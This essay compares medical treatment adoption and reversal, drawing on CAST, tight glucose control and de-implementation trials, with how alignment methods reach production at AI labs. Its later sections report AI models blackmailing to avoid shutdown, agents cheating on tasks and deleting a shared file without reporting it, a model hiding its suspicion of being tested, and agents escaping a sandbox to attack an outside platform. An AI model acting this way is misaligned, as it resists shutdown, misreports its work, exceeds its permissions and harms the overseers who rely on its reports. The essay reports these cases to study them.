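Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, draws on a history by Bennett Holman to explain how the US drug regulator came to accept this reasoning. The regulator and the drug companies held a conference on what evidence approval should require. The conference settled on suppression of extra beats rather than survival, although the experts there disagreed. On Holman's account, the chairman had company support and headed off critical discussion.

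Flecainide went on sale in the United States in 1986 and encainide in 1987. By April 1989 their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them, according to Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

The trial in that title, known as CAST, tested whether the drugs kept heart attack survivors alive. Investigators first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned those for whom it did to the drug or a placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as their makers promised. Beta blockers, which doctors were adopting much more slowly, improved survival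 in similar patients, apparently without relying on suppressing extra beats.

Nobody knows how many people the two drugs killed. If all 200,000 users had faced the risk seen in CAST, the drugs would have killed about 9,300 in ten months, but many users were taking them for other rhythm problems. At a congressional hearing in 1991, a subcommittee chairman cited an estimate of up to 3,000 deaths. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, traces that estimate to an informal survey of cardiologists. A popular book, *Deadly Medicine*, compared the toll to that of a war. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) found that national death rates from coronary disease kept falling steadily while the drugs were on sale. They ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. Their method could easily miss a smaller toll, because 3,000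 deaths over two or three years would raise an annual death rate of more than 100 per 100,000 people by only about 0.5.

### Tight blood sugar control

In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that keeping blood sugar within a narrow, normal range reduced deaths in a surgical intensive care unit. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations pushed hard for the practice in both surgical and medical units. The Leuven researchers then failed to repeat the result in their own medical unit.

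A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, enrolled 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals and compared a target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre with a looser one of 180 or less (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*). Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Tight control led to about one extra death for every 38 patients, the same ratio at which propranolol prevented deaths in the 1982 trial. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tight group and 0.5% of the other.

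The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.02 to 1.28) nearly includes 1, which would mean no effect. But the interval makes the benefit described in the guidelines unlikely. In the looser group, 69% of patients also received insulin.

### Covid-19 and the cost of both errors

Thomson and colleagues note that during the covid-19 pandemic, people took up treatments such as ivermectin before there was mature evidence for them. Treatments backed by sound evidence can also be given to the wrong patients, as happened with dexamethasone in the pandemic and with spironolactone in Ontario.

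The pandemic was also the clearest case for speed. In a 2022 talk, Proctor, a leading implementation researcher, cited a projection that a one-week delay in measures to limit the virus's spread would have raised deaths from 482 to 1,304, and a two-week delay to 3,292. The projected deaths rise so steeply because infections multiply from week to week. Delay in treating a chronic illness usually does about the same harm each week, so waiting for better evidence is easier to justify.

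### How often tests overturn established practice

Medical reversal occurs when better evidence shows that an established practice does not work or does harm. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

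The 40% figure applies to the practices that were tested, not to medicine as a whole. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and a leading journal has reason to prefer surprising results. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them don't work. If researchers test 50 of the bad ones and 72 of the 900 good ones, 41% of the tests will end in reversal, although only 10% of the practices are bad. The figure could also be too low for medicine as a whole, since harmful practices that nobody has questioned will not appear in the sample. The study does establish that reversal is common enough for doctors to take a trial of a familiar treatment seriously.

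A reversal does not always mean the original trial was wrong, because the care around a treatment can change, as it did for beta blockers.

### Why stopping is harder than starting

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, compared how American doctors responded to the two blood sugar trials. The study covered more than 300,000 patients in 113 intensive care units between 2001 and 2012 (American College of Physicians, 2015). Control gradually tightened after the favourable trial and changed little after the one that found harm. Blood sugar readings are an imperfect guide to what doctors intended, though, since even before either trial 17.2% of patients had readings in the tight range on their first day.

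Doctors often cannot see the harm their treatments cause. A cardiologist who gave the drug to 22 patients like those in CAST would expect one extra death in ten months. Such patients sometimes die anyway, and every heart recording would show that the drug was working. Stopping also requires doctors to accept that they may have hurt people. Companies pay representatives to promote new drugs, but few organisations pay anyone to visit doctors and persuade them to stop using old ones.

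Methods that speed adoption can then make a practice harder to withdraw. *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009), a blog post published by the Society of Hospital Medicine days after the NICE-SUGAR results, criticized national bodies for repeatedly turning single striking studies into quality measures, only for later studies to undermine them. One example was giving beta blockers to every patient having surgery. A hospital that has written a practice into its order forms, training and bonus payments has to change all three, and until it does, new doctors keep learning the old practice.

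Encainide and flecainide are an important exception. Anderson and colleagues report that sales of this class of drugs fell by 75% after CAST. The deaths were unmistakable, and the regulator could change the drugs' labels, which nobody could do for a blood sugar target. The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* by 26 April 1989, more than three months before the journal article. Doctors were angry that their patients heard first. The agencies thought that warning doctors separately would have taken months and that more patients might have died.

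The broader move away from older heart rhythm drugs was slow, according to AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*. Doctors can also stop using a drug in too many patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended CAST's warning from heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions whom the trial never studied.

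### Trials of de-implementation

De-implementation means deliberately reducing or stopping a practice that is ineffective or harmful. Health services can remove a practice, replace it with another, reduce its use or restrict it to certain patients. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (*BMJ Medicine*, 2025) found 140 randomised trials and could pool results from 69. More than half of the 140 trials aimed to cut antibiotic use.

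In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors used less of the targeted care. The prediction interval is the range in which the effect of a similar programme elsewhere would probably fall.

| Strategy, compared with none | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | 0.65 to 1.15 | Low |
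| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.48 to 1.40 | Low |
| Educating clinicians, with decision support | 4 | 0.77 (0.34 to 1.77) | 0.12 to 5.00 | Very low |
| Educating clinicians, with feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | 0.41 to 1.30 | Moderate |
| Educating patients | 4 | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | 0.07 to 7.47 | Low |
| Educating patients and clinicians | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | 0.34 to 1.21 | Low |
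| Educating both, with decision support | 3 | 0.61 (0.36 to 1.04) | 0.007 to 5.36 | Low |
| Educating both, with feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | 0.18 to 1.00 | Low |

Education plus feedback for clinicians has the best evidence, and it cut low-value care by about 7 percentage points. Feedback alone cut it by about 4, and education plus feedback combined with patient education cut it by 11. Teaching patients probably helps because some of them ask for antibiotics that won't work. But the trials disagreed so much that every prediction interval reaches or includes no effect, so a manager who copies one of these programmes can't count on it working. More intensive versions of education plus feedback did better (0.59 against 0.82). Programmes based on a theory did not clearly do better than others, which is another disappointing result for implementation frameworks.

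The 4-point effect of feedback lies between the median and the mean gain from feedback that aims to get doctors to do more, so these trials don't show that getting doctors to stop is harder. But they mostly concern overuse of treatments that some patients need, and doctors already knew that antibiotics don't cure colds. The trials don't test persuading doctors to abandon something they believe in, as NICE-SUGAR required, which may be much harder.

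Such programmes could also lead doctors to withhold care that patients need, but 16 of the 17 trials that measured appropriate care found that it stayed the same or increased. Only 14 of the 140 reported any effect on patients' health, and none found harm.

### What FAST recommends about speed

The Framework to Assess Speed of Translation comes from Proctor, Ramsey and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*. It is mainly a guide to measuring speed and what affects it: the practice, the people adopting it, their circumstances and the strategies used. Researchers might record the time from a treatment's availability to its adoption, or the time staff need to learn to deliver it properly. *Enhancing Impact* quotes the framework's definition of speed, which measures time from a recommendation that combines evidence good enough to act on, so waiting for a second trial before making that recommendation would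 not count as slowness.

The FAST framework supports a slower pace on the grounds that safe and successful implementation needs adequate evidence, but it gives no threshold for slowing down. Brownson and colleagues, discussing the framework, write that speed may be unwarranted when the evidence is still developing or when nobody has thoroughly tested a treatment's safety. Thomson and colleagues add that work such as building trust and finding local champions takes time, and that a deliberate delay can leave room to adapt a practice so that it lasts.

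An earlier paper, *The Current and Evolving Role of Translational Research*, offers a rough formula:

pace = evidence × demand ÷ (risk + cost)

Risk in this formula is the risk of using the treatment divided by the risk of not using it, so a deadly disease justifies moving faster. The formula is a hypothesis for researchers to test, and its terms have no units. CAST shows a weakness in the formula. Encainide scores well if "evidence" means proof that a drug suppresses extra beats, but close to zero if it means proof that patients live longer, and that low score should have prevented its adoption. Demand is also a poor reason for speed when patients want something that doesn't work, as some did with ivermectin for COVID-19.

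*Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* (Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey, 2026) used FAST to explain why doctors quickly gave children with multiple sclerosis new drugs but were slow to prepare them for the move to adult care. The drugs were urgently needed, had effects that doctors could see on scans, and had a prescriber who was clearly responsible. Encainide and flecainide had much the same advantages. These features help to predict how fast a treatment will spread, but doctors can't use them to judge whether it should.

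## How alignment methods reach production at frontier AI laboratories

A new drug reaches most patients only after thousands of doctors have decided to prescribe it. A method for aligning AI with people's intentions needs far fewer decisions, because only a handful of companies, the frontier laboratories, train the most capable models. If one of them uses a method in production, meaning in the models it deploys rather than in its experiments, all its users get the result at once. Some methods have reached production within months of publication, and others were in production before anyone published them. Debate, a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, has not yet reached production.

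### How a laboratory builds a model

In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to follow instructions, so the laboratory trains it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards the better attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put this later training at less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, but Anthropic has since greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

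Most alignment methods change the training that follows pretraining, but some now add a stage between pretraining and alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on documents discussing the rules their developer wanted them to follow. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the rules in the documents.

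Testing comes next. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic ran it through simulated scenarios, examined its internal workings, monitored pilot use and brought in outside testers, according to its *Sabotage Risk Report*. It deployed the model to its own staff before customers. After release, software monitors some of the model's activity, including the code changes it proposes inside the company. An alignment method could enter this process as a change to training, a new test or a new monitor. The cases with the clearest dates involve training, because laboratories describe it in papers and in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

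### Six methods and their dates

| Method | Who invented it | First publication | First documented production use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers | June 2017 | InstructGPT, default from January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Debate | OpenAI researchers | May 2018 | None by October 2026 | More than 8 years so far |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | Claude, 2023 | About a year at most |
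| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | 20 December 2024 | o1, by 5 December 2024 | Used before publication |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic with outside researchers, and a separate outside group | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026 | About 4 months at most |
| Constitution documents and ethical-advice data | Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Used before publication |

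*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained an AI system to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having people without expertise compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour. The system learned to predict which clip people would prefer and used the prediction as its reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it a complicated new behaviour. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model, by hiring people to write good answers and rank the model's own, then training the model to produce answers they would rank highly.

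As with beta blockers, the measured delay depends on which endpoint is chosen. OpenAI deployed an early InstructGPT model in January 2021, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) notes that the early versions had learned only from examples people wrote, not from people's rankings of answers. Later versions became the default a year afterwards, and ChatGPT used the same methods (OpenAI, 2022). The method also improved the product, since OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

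*Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgments about harm with those of an AI model working from a short written list of principles. One motive was to save time by letting a laboratory change its aims without collecting new human labels. Anthropic (2023) reported that crowdworkers found the resulting models more helpful and less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone.

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its developer's safety policies. OpenAI puts the policies in the prompt and collects answers in which the model reasons about them. It then removes the policies from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text, so that the model learns to recall the policies unaided. Next, it applies reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that can see the policies. OpenAI (2024) named the method in the o1 system card, dated 5 December, and explained it 15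 days later in the announcement *Deliberative alignment* (2024).

### Inoculation prompting, adopted within months

Two groups published inoculation prompting at about the same time. The method is for training data that teach a bad habit along with a useful skill, such as code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Researchers add an instruction asking for the bad habit to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. They think the instruction makes the habit less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less.

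Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the method reduced bad habits in four settings with little loss of useful skills. But it could be brittle. In one setting, telling the model to "respond" instead of "behave" as if a user's answer were correct was much less effective. They tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for later work. By February 2026 Anthropic was using the method in its highest-risk reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 4.6, and it later used it as a backup in training Claude Mythos Preview.

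Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some instructions could bring the bad behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) then found that models trained this way misbehaved even under some harmless instructions. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested a refined version of the method on three open models. In the informative tests, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the training instruction. Replacing the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type cut the rate to 8% or less, but this fix failed against flattery and harassment. Researchers were therefore still finding the method's limits after it was in production, though all these experiments deliberately used bad training data and don't show that Claude has the same weakness.

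### A method Anthropic dropped and a method nobody uses

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations, which had been enough when people mainly used models to chat, but in the dilemmas the model could use tools.

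Anthropic first tried to stop its models from blackmailing by training them on scenarios like those in its test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenarios. Anthropic used this training in production only for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a rare documented case of a laboratory abandoning an alignment method.

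In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training answers that explained the reasons for good behaviour reduced misalignment more than answers that only showed the behaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation cut the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3%. A set in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice worked as well as a set of dilemmas 28 times its size. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

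In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that a judge could use this method to settle questions much too hard to check directly. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two systems competed to convince it.

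*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using debate or similar oversight protocols in production. The evidence for debate is also incomplete. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists what a developer would have to show, including that a system that wins debates is mostly honest and that it stays honest after release. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on what a model can learn, not only on which answers a judge can certify. The eight-year delay is closer to the laboratory block in medicine than to the practice block, because nobody yet has the kind of evidence for debate that would make its absence from production a failure of uptake.

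### What the dates leave out

The table measures the time between documents. A laboratory may use a method for a year before mentioning it, and if it publishes only after deployment, the gap is negative no matter how long the work took. If OpenAI had spent two years developing deliberative alignment, the table would look the same. Anthropic removed some passages from its public sabotage report because they were commercially sensitive. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a critical essay on working at frontier laboratories, warns that strict agreements may bar staff from taking alignment insights elsewhere.

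The table also mostly includes successes, because a method that a team tries for a month and drops rarely gets a paper. It covers the products of only two companies. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a public alignment agenda for Google DeepMind, so the company's absence from the production column doesn't mean it uses no such methods. The short gaps therefore show that quick adoption is possible, but they can't be used to estimate the average gap.

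### Few adopters and instant reach

Adoption is faster because someone who wants a laboratory to use a method has to convince only a training team and its managers, not a whole profession. The method also reaches nearly all users on the day the model is released. Like a default setting in a hospital's records system, it benefits them even if they never hear about it or agree with it.

But some of the delay may have moved inside the company. Limited computing power, limited engineering time and release dates can crowd out a good method, much as a fifteen-minute appointment does in medicine. The critical essay argues that the leading laboratories devote most of their resources to making models more capable. Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 fits this explanation only partly. The company's safety training had fallen behind the way people used the models, but it changed within a few model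 generations once tests exposed the problem.

AI may make engineers' time less of a constraint. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 agents look for ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The agents mostly refined methods from the published literature, so publishing a method may now help it reach production even if no engineer has time to read the paper.

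Mistakes also spread instantly. Researchers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of bad intentions. If the scoring system can see that reasoning, training may teach the model to make it look good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring system. The error affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. This was a failure of fidelity, like a nurse skipping a step on a checklist, but it affected three models rather than one patient.

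### Inventors, costs and competitors

Laboratory staff helped invent every method in the table. This should speed adoption, because the people who understand a method can work in the same building as those who train the models, but it isn't enough. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, both helped write the 2017 paper on human feedback and the 2018 paper on debate, yet of the two methods, only human feedback became standard at OpenAI and Anthropic.

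A better explanation for the difference is that human feedback was ready sooner and made the product better. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that a method is less likely to be adopted if it makes models worse at tasks people care about, a loss it called an "alignment tax". Human feedback lowered InstructGPT's scores on some academic tasks, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment also brought commercial benefits, since the models refused fewer harmless requests.

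Laboratories therefore have much the same incentive as drug companies, and adopt alignment methods fastest when those methods also improve their products. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the field, argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Laboratories don't always follow this incentive, however. Anthropic says it avoids training Claude on extremely long or real-world tasks that might reward seeking power, although such tasks would presumably make the model more capable. Competition makes such restraint expensive, so it probably slows adoption of the methods that cost the most.

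Secrecy slows the spread of methods between laboratories, but it is hard to judge by how much, because the laboratories also publish a lot. Wichers and colleagues, for example, released the code for inoculation prompting, so any competitor could try it the same week. The details that make a method work in a particular company's training system are less likely to become public.

### Models that last a few months

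Laboratories replace their models every few months, so new methods have frequent chances to enter production. This also makes mistakes easier to reverse, as Anthropic's short use of test-like training shows. But evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method's score was the share of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability that it closed. Working with small open models, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method scored 0.94 on new maths problems but only 0.47 on new coding problems.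 When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that it tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit.

Successive models are often similar enough that evidence about one applies to the next. Anthropic's sabotage report relies on this when it argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because the similar Opus 4.5 showed no sign of them in wide use. The report adds that this argument would not cover all future models. A laboratory can't apply it to a model that is much more capable or that people use in a new way, which is when the laboratory most needs evidence.

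### Weak measures and models that notice tests

Alignment has no agreed outcome measure or standard trial, whereas medicine has death rates and randomised trials. Laboratories can therefore adopt a method faster, based on their own tests and without satisfying a guideline committee, but they can also more easily adopt one that doesn't work. Medicine's standards have failed too, as the approval of encainide showed. Laboratories also have an advantage over doctors, because they can train two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and compare them. Kutasov and colleagues made many such comparisons, though mostly on models that were no longer the newest. Repeating a full frontier training run just for comparison would be very expensive.

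Good comparisons still need a trustworthy measure. The scenarios that nearly eliminated blackmail by Sonnet 4.5 had much less effect on its behaviour elsewhere, so the test result made the model look better aligned than it was. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said in 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

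A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the model's internals found signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Doctors also behave differently when observed, and hidden observers can often avoid that problem. Laboratories can look for suspicion inside the model, as Anthropic did, but finding it doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. This should slow a careful laboratory down, because a method that passes every test may only have taught the model to recognise tests.

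Publishing a test creates a problem, because later models may be pretrained on text about it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

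## Which methods from medicine carry over to alignment

A method from medicine has a good chance of working on alignment if a frontier laboratory also has the conditions that made it work in clinics. Trials on doctors can suggest what to try, but only results from AI companies can show whether it works there. The table gives a verdict on each method, inferred from the medical evidence and the documented examples in the table.

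| Method | What made it work in medicine | Does that hold in a laboratory? | Documented in AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with peer comparison | Clinicians saw a shortfall they could fix | Partly, since the measures are noisy and narrow | Public test scores | Worth using, effect unknown |
| Defaults and shared tools | The system carried out the choice | Yes, if the tool fits in-house code | Open test environments, a standard instruction | Best prospect |
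| Outreach and opinion leaders | A trusted person answered objections | Yes, but outsiders need access | Short visits to investigate incidents | Promising |
| Promotion | Switching drugs cost the doctor little | Mostly not, since the laboratory bears the cost | Companies publicising their own methods | Weak, unless the money pays for engineering |
| Payment and rules | The task was clear and neglected | Partly, since the measures are easy to game | State laws, a lawsuit | Useful with outside checks |
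| Trials built into routine work | Assignment was easy and records already existed | Yes, more than in hospitals | Large experiments on finished models | Strong |
| Hybrid designs | One study tested effect and delivery | Yes | Partial examples | Strong |
| Waiting for replication | Later trials caught harmful treatments | Yes, but models change quickly | Pauses in risky training | Depends on how the method could fail |

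### Public scores as feedback

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks, or standard tests, that reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

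| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These scores let each company compare itself with the best performers, a form of feedback supported by trials with doctors. They don't show which alignment methods a company used. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, but they differ in size, age and training as well as in any method meant to reduce cheating. To find out whether a method worked, a company would have to train the same model with and without it.

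Small differences in the table may also be noise. Faisal reports 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. If that means 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% amounts to a single run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain its lead over Gemini 4 Neon but not over Grok 4.7.

A good score on cheating is weak evidence about a model's other behaviour. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

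Cheating by AI models is also hard to count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited attempts at a cybersecurity benchmark and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. It contrasts this with an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The two figures have different denominators, as the early counts of beta-blocker use did, and probably cover different models. NIST warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its own cheating figures lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

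Lists of incidents are even weaker as feedback. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 121 of them rated severe, and labels them as reports, not verified events. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws partly on METR's own tests. Neither gives the rate of incidents relative to use, which matters because a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one that behaves worse.

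Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also limits what a company can learn from a bad score. In medicine, feedback to doctors worked better when it came with a plan of action. One way to protect the test and still give useful feedback would be to show each company the full records for a random half of the scenarios. If its next model improved only on that half, the company probably trained to the test. If the model also improved on the hidden half, and by more than models from companies that received only a score, the feedback probably helped.

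### Shared tools and defaults

Standard training code could work for an AI lab the way preset options in record systems worked for hospitals. Once engineers build a method into the code, it applies to every later model unless someone removes it. Reminders add much less here, because few people need reminding and no one has to be persuaded again for each user.

Because defaults reach so widely, a bad one is dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If a task rewards a shortcut, every model trained on it is taught to cheat.

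Several outsiders have built tools that could help. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in a leading set of coding tasks, so that software can catch a cheating agent without relying on a person's or another model's judgment. The environments and the records of agents' runs are public, so any laboratory can use them now. A laboratory could also train on them, which would spoil them as a test.

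The closest thing to a guideline is a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It describes tests of dangerous abilities, such as comparing how often novices succeed at a simulated task with and without a model's help, but it does not recommend alignment methods.

Kouremetis tested something close to a default. He gave 22 models 23 tasks under three conditions: ordinary instructions, an added instruction to solve the task legitimately, and a longer warning that listed forbidden behaviour and the consequences. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the harshest wording, and some cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more with the warning, but each model had only 23 attempts per condition, so one or two extra cheats could produce the rise.

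The average gain is large for a sentence or two of text, which a developer could add with almost no effort. But an instruction that helps one model may do nothing for the next, so it needs retesting with each release. The most convincing evidence would come from copying the hospital that preset an order for a blood test, then removed the preset and watched orders fall. An AI laboratory can switch off a component in a copy of its training system and see whether the bad behaviour returns.

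### Visits and trusted colleagues

Outreach visits should suit AI laboratories well, because a visitor has only a few training teams to reach, and those teams can explain exactly why a method won't fit. The obstacle is access, since much of what a visitor would need to see is secret.

Some companies have begun to let outsiders investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, Anthropic also plans to bring in METR to review incidents.

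These visitors came to investigate, whereas an educator tries to change a practice. Still, the visits show that a company can give outsiders access to sensitive material, and a longer stay could allow both investigation and education. A staff exchange might do more, since someone who spends six months on a training team learns which methods are too slow or too fragile to use. To judge whether such a stay works, the visitor could record the recommended changes in advance, and someone could later count how many the company made and check whether it had already planned them.

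Opinion leaders are harder to assess. Many of the researchers whom laboratory staff trust most already work in the laboratories, and two of them helped invent debate, which still hasn't reached production. Trust probably speeds up the adoption of a method that is ready but does little for one that isn't. Companies may also influence each other. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That is plausible, but it depends on what the competitors would have done anyway, which nobody can observe.

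### Who pays to spread a method that earns nothing

Drug promotion worked best when doctors were choosing between similar drugs, because they gave up nothing by switching. A laboratory that adopts an alignment method has to use engineering time and computing power, and sometimes ends up with a less useful product. Advertising would not change that. Methods that improve the product need no outside sponsor, because the company selling the model already has reason to use them.

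The remaining methods are the counterparts of unpatented drugs, which governments and insurers sometimes paid to promote. Governments, charities and large customers are the most likely sponsors, and they would probably get more from paying to help companies adopt these methods than from publicizing them. A funder could pay to test a method on a large open model, write code that works with common training systems, and maintain the code as models change. The $3.7 million US campaign for cheap diuretics cost about $200 per doctor reached. The same money, split among a handful of companies, could give each several engineers for about a year.

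Persuading a company to use an alignment method takes little effort, but adopting the method takes a lot. The opposite is true of most prescriptions. A fair test would fund this work for a random selection of similarly promising methods, then check which of the funded and unfunded methods appear in the documents that companies publish with new models.

### Customers, insurers and the law

Customers already have a reason to care about some alignment failures. A business that pays an agent to fix its software loses money if the agent fakes the result, so a low cheating score may help sell a model. Insurers could add to this incentive by charging more to companies that deploy badly behaved agents. Both incentives are weaker for rare disasters, because a customer may never experience one and most of the harm would fall on other people.

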